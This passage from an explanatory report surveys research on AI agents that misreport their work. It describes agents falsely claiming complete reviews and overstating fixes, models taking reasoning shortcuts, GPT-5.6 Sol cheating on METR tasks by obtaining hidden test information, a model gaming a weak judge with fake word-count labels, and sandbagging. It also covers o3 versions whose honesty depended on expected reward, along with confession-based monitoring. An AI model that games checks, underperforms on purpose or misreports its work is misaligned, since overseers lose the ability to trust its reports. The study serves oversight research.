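| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

Eighty percent of the incomplete reviews were misleading in one of the last two ways. A checker who only extracts claims from reports would rate Grok the most honest of these three, because a report that doesn't mention the unread files contains no false claim to extract. To catch omissions, the checker has to start from the request and identify what the agent left undone.

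The false claims also concealed mistakes. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had touched every file.

Yang and colleagues looked at 435 reports from developers' everyday work with coding agents and found that 37% contained at least one unfaithful claim. They count a claim as unfaithful if it goes beyond what the records establish, even if it might be true, so the share of reports containing a falsehood is probably lower. *AgentSWE* is stricter and counts a final report as unfaithful only if the records contradict it.

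Few of these problems involve wholly invented work. Yang and colleagues also sorted 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent raised a search limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The agent had made the edit, but the page still requested 100 results.

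A model can do much of this checking. Yang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the logs and a list of common kinds of misreporting, and it caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60% when they simply asked it to find them. The detailed instructions also raised the share of its accusations that were correct from 79% to 91%. The same team wrote the instructions and labeled the reports, so part of the improvement may come from the model learning the team's standards. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes other tools that make it easier to match claims to tool results by recording which result supports each claim as the agent writes it.

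Developers have started to check whether their own models misreport their work. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for false claims of completion. They also note Anthropic's acknowledgment that Opus 5 can pass on claims from helper agents without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors seen in coding work.

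### Why a confident report scores well

Suppose an agent can finish 60 of 100 tasks, and the evaluator reads only its reports. If the agent admits that 40 tasks are unfinished, it scores 60. If it reports success every time and the evaluator accepts 30% of the false reports, it scores 72 for the same work. An evaluator who ignores the reports and tests the results would give 60 in both cases. Testing removes the reward for false reports without rewarding honest ones, because an unfinished task scores zero whether or not the agent admits it. Most benchmarks likewise give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer.

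Yang and colleagues cite a case from Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model learned to predict what an agent's tools would return. The model began adding claims of success to its predictions, and the judge's scores rose even though the predictions were no more accurate.

Training can also tie a model's honesty to its beliefs about the evaluator. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and company leaders who demand honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. Each copy then faced a task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The difference in beliefs had little effect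 on the early version's honesty but a large effect on the late version's. A test about falsifying regulatory reports had the same result. The experiment suggests that an agent may report honestly only while it expects honesty to be rewarded, but it doesn't show how a released model behaves, because these were unfinished models in artificial situations.

### Right answers reached by shortcuts

A model's claim that it derived a result is harder to check than its claim that it ran tests, because a derivation often leaves no record except the written solution. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined solutions to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems to see whether the models had done the reasoning that each problem was meant to test. They call it a shortcut when a model replaces an essential step with guessing, searching or an unproven formula. In one chemistry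 problem, a model that was supposed to identify a salt from its share of metal recalled a plausible salt and confirmed that the share matched, but never ruled out the alternatives. Trying candidates isn't always a shortcut, since a solution that covers every possibility can be a valid proof.

For the audit, experts with PhDs labeled 300 solutions blind, with one expert per solution. The researchers used some of these labels to refine the instructions for a panel made up of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The panel votes on each solution without access to the reference answer. When a panel model produced the solution, it doesn't vote, and the other two must agree before the solution counts as a shortcut.

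The panel audited 3,528 solutions by eleven models to competition and expert-level problems. GPT-4.1, an older model, used shortcuts to reach 44.1% of its credited answers, the highest share of the eleven. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest, at 8.2%. Among all solutions, right or wrong, the share that used shortcuts was 2.2% on easy problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam.

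The panel agreed with the experts on 75% of the solutions. It missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts had found and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. One model's solution included the claim that an exhaustive check had shown a number to be prime. The single-model auditor used in an earlier stage had accepted this claim, but an expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1867.

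Ren and colleagues treat all their rates as lower bounds because the panel missed more shortcuts than it falsely reported. But a panel with these error rates would overcount shortcuts whenever their true share was below about 30%. The error rates are distorted, however, because the labeled sample deliberately included extra suspicious solutions. A separate correction for this raised the estimates for the three strongest models in all three subjects. The averages are therefore probably too low, but a low figure for a single model, such as Gemini's 8.2%, could be too high.

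The researchers also tried forbidding shortcuts and letting models say they couldn't solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the time. The share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. More than half of the drop in accuracy therefore came from losing correct answers reached by shortcuts, but the instructions also prevented some sound work.

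Ren and colleagues suggest that training on final answers teaches models to take shortcuts, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a proof and giving up gets none. They offer this conjecture "without claiming causality" and say that testing it would take a controlled training experiment. Their comparison of successive models doesn't fit a simple version of the idea. Shortcuts became less common with each new version of GPT and Gemini they tested, but in Claude Opus they fell from 50.3% of solutions in version 4.5 to 20.4% in version 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8.

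### One model, three scores

Shortcuts can make a model's capability hard to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In some cases, the model obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer.

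| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

How an evaluator counts cheating can greatly change a model's measured horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solving three honestly, failing three and cheating on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. Tasks of that length would then be beyond the model's horizon, exactly at it or well within it, respectively. Counting cheating as failure can understate what the model could have done honestly, while counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no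 data on several of its most informative long tasks.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model's software and research abilities weren't far beyond those of other leading models, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

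METR was partly reassured because the misbehavior was so easy to see. METR says it could become more worried if a future model appeared to misbehave much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

### Rewarding a separate confession

Developers can't check every claim against logs, so OpenAI has tried to make models more likely to report their own failures. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which the model first answers and is then asked for a second report, called a confession. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward for its answer and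 earn more by admitting that it cheated.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and gave it tests designed to provoke bad behavior. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess 4.4% of the time. OpenAI's wording suggests that this is a share of all answers, so the share of violations that went unconfessed would be larger. For example, if the model had broken instructions in a quarter of its answers, it would have failed to confess about 18% of the violations.

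In another experiment, OpenAI used a deliberately weak judge for both rewards. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. The judge's verdicts on the answers became less accurate during training, but the confessions became more honest, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

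*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares rewards to explain why a model might confess honestly. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the judge, so tricking the judge has the higher expected reward. The model might also have a 50% chance of getting away with a lie in its confession, but it can instead admit the trick and point to the evidence, which even a weak judge can check. If the judge accepts honest admissions more than half the time, honesty has the higher expected reward. The argument assumes that admitting a fault is easier than constructing a convincing lie. By the same reasoning, the method doesn't need an answer key, so developers could use it throughout training.

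Confessions reveal bad behavior but don't prevent it, and OpenAI calls the work a small-scale proof of concept. Most of the violations they missed occurred when the model was confused or failed to detect its mistake. The method is therefore better suited to catching skipped tests than false claims about the world. If a model had learned from the fake studies that bixonimania exists, its confession wouldn't report that error.

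A confession also covers only what the model is asked to report. In Barak and colleagues' test of sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming, confessions appeared to get worse after training. In most of the cases counted as misses, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid a high score. In many of their early comparisons, a monitor that read confessions did worse than one that read the model's reasoning, although they note that some of those tests were poorly suited to confessions.

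A confession is another report by the model about its own work. If the model is honest only because honesty earns the reward, it may stop being honest when it expects a different reward, as the late version of o3 did. Where a log exists, a developer can check the confession against it, just as with the original report.
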